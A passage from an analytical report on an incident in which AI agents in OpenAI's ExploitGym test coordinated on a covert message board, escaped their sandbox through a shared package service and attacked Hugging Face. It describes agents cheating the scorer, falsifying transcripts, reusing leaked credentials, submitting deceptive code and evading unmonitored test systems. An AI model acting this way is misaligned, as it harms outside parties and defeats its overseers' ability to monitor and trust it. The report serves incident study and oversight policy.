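The discovery on 5 July was the best basis for a prediction. It involved the same test, the same service and the research model that later led the attack, and it supported the specific forecast that agents would attack the service again if the test resumed. OpenAI's repair blocked the route that responders knew about, but less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents had reached the internet by another route. The repair had the same weakness as the FAA's directive after the Lion Air crash, because it left the original assumption in place. To keep the agents apart, OpenAI still relied on a service they could all reach, even though agents had been exploiting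 it for more than a week.

The incident fits the pattern that Turner described. The observations in late May and on 27 June had already shown that agents could communicate and get online. OpenAI says that the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July outage. But its on-call staff had traced the board to ExploitGym eight days earlier.

An engineer could have found other facts by inspecting the design. For example, the agents were supposed to be isolated but all depended on a single service, so one weakness in it could let them both communicate with each other and reach the internet. This is a common-cause failure, much like the one in the dosing system. Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that the agents did not need direct access to such a service, because a person or another agent could have fetched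 the packages and put them in a read-only location. He said this after the attack, but his argument does not depend on knowing about it.

Another was a gap in monitoring. OpenAI used other models to check its agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It had concentrated on agents that wrote code for its staff and had not extended the checks to tests such as ExploitGym. People familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that was not monitored by default, according to The Decoder. Anyone with a list of the monitored systems could have seen the gap. Together, these two facts show that a path to harm existed and that a safeguard was missing, but not how likely an attack was.

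ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, so some of the unsolved tasks may be impossible rather than just hard. METR's risk report of May 2026, which Wijk and colleagues cite, had found that agents often broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. METR also found that it could not confidently measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities because the model tried to cheat so often (Fortune, 2026). An analyst could have predicted from these facts that many ExploitGym agents would try to cheat. The same facts are much weaker grounds for predicting an attack on another company, because most of the cheating that OpenAI has found consists of looking up answers on public websites or in a program's version history.

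One reported warning sounds more like a prediction than any of these. According to OODA Loop, the Financial Times reported after the attack that OpenAI had been told its training approach could lead to "a breakaway hacking incident". The report cites unnamed people, who also said earlier tests had shown models escaping their environments and attempting real damage. OpenAI's own timeline supports the claim about escapes. But the published account does not include the warning's date, wording or recipient, or the number of other warnings OpenAI received. A dated memo naming the shared package service would be strong evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Until one appears, the alert of 27 June is better evidence, because OpenAI itself has described what its staff concluded.

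The Stack also found an "eerily similar" risk in a talk on 1 July by the OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj, who said that models might try to take over a system in an "overzealous" attempt to help. His remark looks like a prediction mainly in hindsight. Bhardwaj was giving the usual reason for putting agents in sandboxes, and he was talking about isolating each agent, whereas the route to the internet was through the package service.

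The combined evidence available on 6 July was enough to predict that some agents would again break into the service and get online. It did not show that Hugging Face would be the victim or suggest that hundreds of agents would work together. But OpenAI did not need that much detail to keep the test switched off, since waiting would only have delayed its measurement of the models.

More testing would not necessarily have given a better forecast. Suppose one agent in 10,000 starts a message board. A trial with 100 agents has about a 1% chance of producing a board, while a run with 20,000 has about an 86% chance. The rule of three assumes that agents act independently, but they no longer do once a board exists. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were already active on the board when the attack began, and that more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. Testers could not have learned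 this from thousands of clean runs by agents working alone.

### Counts, later tests and theories about training

Some of the investigators' findings come from counting items in the records. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote, and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. To check for gaps in the transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

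OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Nobody could use those to work out what share of agents took part, because agents that stayed out were less likely to be included. OpenAI later searched for every agent that had used the board, which made a fair count possible. The figure of 700 is still less certain than the number of messages, because it depends on a judgement about whether an agent's actions amount to joining an attack.

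OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had solved. Those make up 22% of the test, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed on the board as a solved one. This is strong evidence that unsolved tasks were associated with use of the board, but weaker evidence that agents used it because a task was impossible. Agents also work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board. An investigator could separate the two explanations by comparing agents that had done the same amount of reasoning on solved and unsolved tasks.

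OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents but kept the exact number confidential, so the share that used the board is not public. If there were 20,000 agents, about 6% of them used it.

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. It found that this rate "can drop over 100x" when the model has the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. This is useful evidence that the test set-up mattered, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not name the model it tested or give the rates before and after. Even a hundredfold drop might not have prevented the attack. If it had applied evenly to the 700 agents that took part, about seven would have remained, and a single agent started the main message board.

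OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Engineers can check part of this claim by running the monitor on the records from the incident. They would also need to know how many false alarms it raises and whether OpenAI adjusted it after studying this attack, since a monitor usually does well on the case its designers had in mind.

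It is harder to know what people would have done with the alert. On 27 June a monitoring tool correctly raised an alert, but on-call staff let the run continue. OpenAI has since changed its rules and now expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An alert under the new rules might well have stopped the attack, but the claim about the monitor does not establish that on its own.

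OpenAI's explanation of why the agents behaved this way is the least certain part of its account. It reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents probed forbidden parts of their surroundings more often as training went on, and were sometimes rewarded for it. One agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score. OpenAI thinks such rewards may have taught the model to look for similar routes in ExploitGym. It also believes the unauthorised messages grew out of training in which agents learned to work together using an approved tool.

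Both explanations are plausible, but a behaviour that becomes more common during training could have another cause. The model was also becoming more capable and persistent, and either change might lead to more probing even without a reward for it. OpenAI also trained the model during the weeks when an earlier message board existed, so the model may have learned to use one from direct experience. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to train similar models with and without the faulty tasks, the teamwork training and the board. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the unsolved tasks are a contextual factor that OpenAI could read from its records, while the training is a system factor that it can so far only infer.

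### Two accounts of the agents' motive

In July, OpenAI said its models had been looking for secret information they could use to cheat, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) again named attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

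The difference comes from a mistake the agents made. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But some had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. They spent days looking for a way to fool that check, and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check and would have given an agent full marks for handing in the flag.

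Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
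| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts as the main motive for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely, and they note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart because a record of an earlier attempt might also show how the scorer had treated it.

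The two accounts overlap. OpenAI also describes the agents' reasoning about the scorer, and says this reasoning led many of them to keep attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag. This favours Wijk and colleagues' emphasis on that reasoning, because a search for answers does not explain why agents that already had the answer continued.

Which account is emphasized affects the choice of remedy. Hiding the solutions better would have done little to stop agents that already had the flag. Telling the agents accurately how the scorer worked might have ended their search, though OpenAI would then have received worthless high scores and might not have noticed the cheating. Removing impossible tasks, or letting an agent report one without losing marks, would help under either account.

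### What the outside investigators could not check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and they expanded and revised their report each time. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI agreed with the investigators on seven questions to investigate and limited the period to 26 June to 13 July. These limits left out the training incidents in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's handling of the warnings. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version. The investigators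 state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

The agents had also tampered with the evidence. Some expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they worked on ways to make a transcript show a different action from the one they had taken. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain such falsified entries. The investigators searched for large or well-hidden falsifications but found only small, obvious trials. A successful falsification would be hard to find, however.

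Many transcripts also ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents. These made mistakes that took time to discover. One missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive.

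All of these helpers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The investigation therefore had the same flaw as the dosing system's check. Asking another company's model the same questions and comparing the answers would have reduced the problem, though OpenAI might have been reluctant to share confidential data with a competitor's model.

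These limits weaken some findings more than others. The account of the agents' motives depends heavily on the helpers' judgement, and the investigators think it is probably too charitable if the helpers were biased towards the agents. The number of messages on the board hardly depends on that judgement.

### From one intrusion to a search of the past

Once OpenAI had a lead, it took one day to confirm that its agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI staff to agents misbehaving in the company's internal systems, but nobody yet knew they were connected to the break-in. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those login details during its own response, and its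 records showed the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package service. The two companies had collected their evidence separately, so the match was convincing. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the attack only after the FBI had been notified, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

OpenAI then had to decide what to switch off. It began stopping ExploitGym on 19 July, before it knew about the link. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down every use of the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and any models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. It also delayed training runs for its most advanced models.

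To contain the research model, OpenAI encrypted it and blocked its own researchers from using it. Wijk and colleagues could therefore read what the model had done, but could not put it back into the same situation to see what it would do. A company could avoid this conflict between containment and investigation by keeping a copy that investigators may run on computers with no outside connection.

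The danger also extended beyond one model. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found credentials that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. OpenAI therefore could not end the problem just by withdrawing the model that led the attack. It also had to remove what the agents had left in its systems and ask whether its other models would behave the same way.

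OpenAI carried out what amounts to an extent-of-condition review, which checks whether the same kind of problem exists elsewhere. It used AI monitors to search the records of millions of past runs, from both training and tests, for cheating, unauthorised messages and attempts to break out. Its review of past activity uncovered earlier cases, including one involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The training records also contained a pattern that was not visible in the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents. That rate stayed roughly level during the run that OpenAI examined, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

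OpenAI improved its monitors by studying the Hugging Face attack, so they are good at finding similar behaviour but may miss other kinds. Readers also can't calculate how often the behaviour occurs from the cases found unless OpenAI publishes how many relevant runs it searched.

The agents' use of exposed Hugging Face tokens in May is a good example of what can be found only by looking back. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting it to the July attack, but it was still a precursor, because agents that could not finish a task used other people's login details at the same outside company. The records existed in May, but OpenAI does not report that anyone recognized them as signs of a precursor until July. With its current monitoring, OpenAI might have found the token use the same day.

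### Who should investigate?

Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI within days of the disclosure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on 26 August, five weeks after it admitted responsibility.

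On 28 July, METR said that an independent investigation of such an incident should cover, among other things, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement with OpenAI covered none of these, so no independent check of the theories about training has been published. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it trained the research model.

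Other critics think attention to the agents is a distraction. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some experts accused OpenAI of wrongly blaming the technology. People made several of the important decisions. They gave the agents a shared service, left the tests outside the main monitoring, let the run continue on 27 June and restarted it on 7 July. The Financial Times report linked the attack to increasingly aggressive training in a race with Anthropic. People who knew OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the number of tests.

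This criticism is right about what is missing. The outside investigators had no mandate to examine those decisions, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing them. Nobody independent has published an account of who received the June alert, what they knew, or how much pressure they were under to finish the tests. The agents' behaviour also needs explaining. Better management might have stopped this attack, but the next organisation to run such agents will still need to know that hundreds of them may break the rules together.

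In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, a permanent body modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents. The NTSB chooses its own questions and can demand records. US law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information. An investigator with those powers could have followed the evidence from the agents' transcripts to the people who handled the alert.

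In 2022 the United States government set up a similar body for hacking, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which studied a 2023 break-in at Microsoft. Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the attackers got in, later realised that it was inaccurate, and corrected it only after the board had repeatedly asked about it. This is a good argument for having an outsider question a company's theories about causes. But such a body can be fragile. The board had no power to compel evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

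The case for voluntary access is that it worked quickly. OpenAI let outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts, made staff available during an emergency and supplied more data on request. An air-accident inquiry often takes a year or more, by which time an AI company may have replaced the models involved. A company that expects punishment may also call its lawyers first and share as little as it can.

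But voluntary access depends on the goodwill of the company under investigation. A company with more to hide could decline to invite anyone, and the need for goodwill can influence what invited investigators write. Wijk and colleagues say they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

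The two approaches can be combined. Researchers could start at once by invitation, as they did here, while a public board with legal powers investigated the questions that the company had left out. If the law barred the use of the board's findings against companies in court, companies would have less reason to refuse the invited researchers.

Neither approach would have helped Hugging Face, because both begin after the harm. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune that the field would benefit from more outside visibility into AI companies before something goes wrong. In this case, OpenAI's staff had found the message board by 27 June. An outsider with access to the alert and the authority to question the decision to continue would have had two weeks to do so before the attack began.
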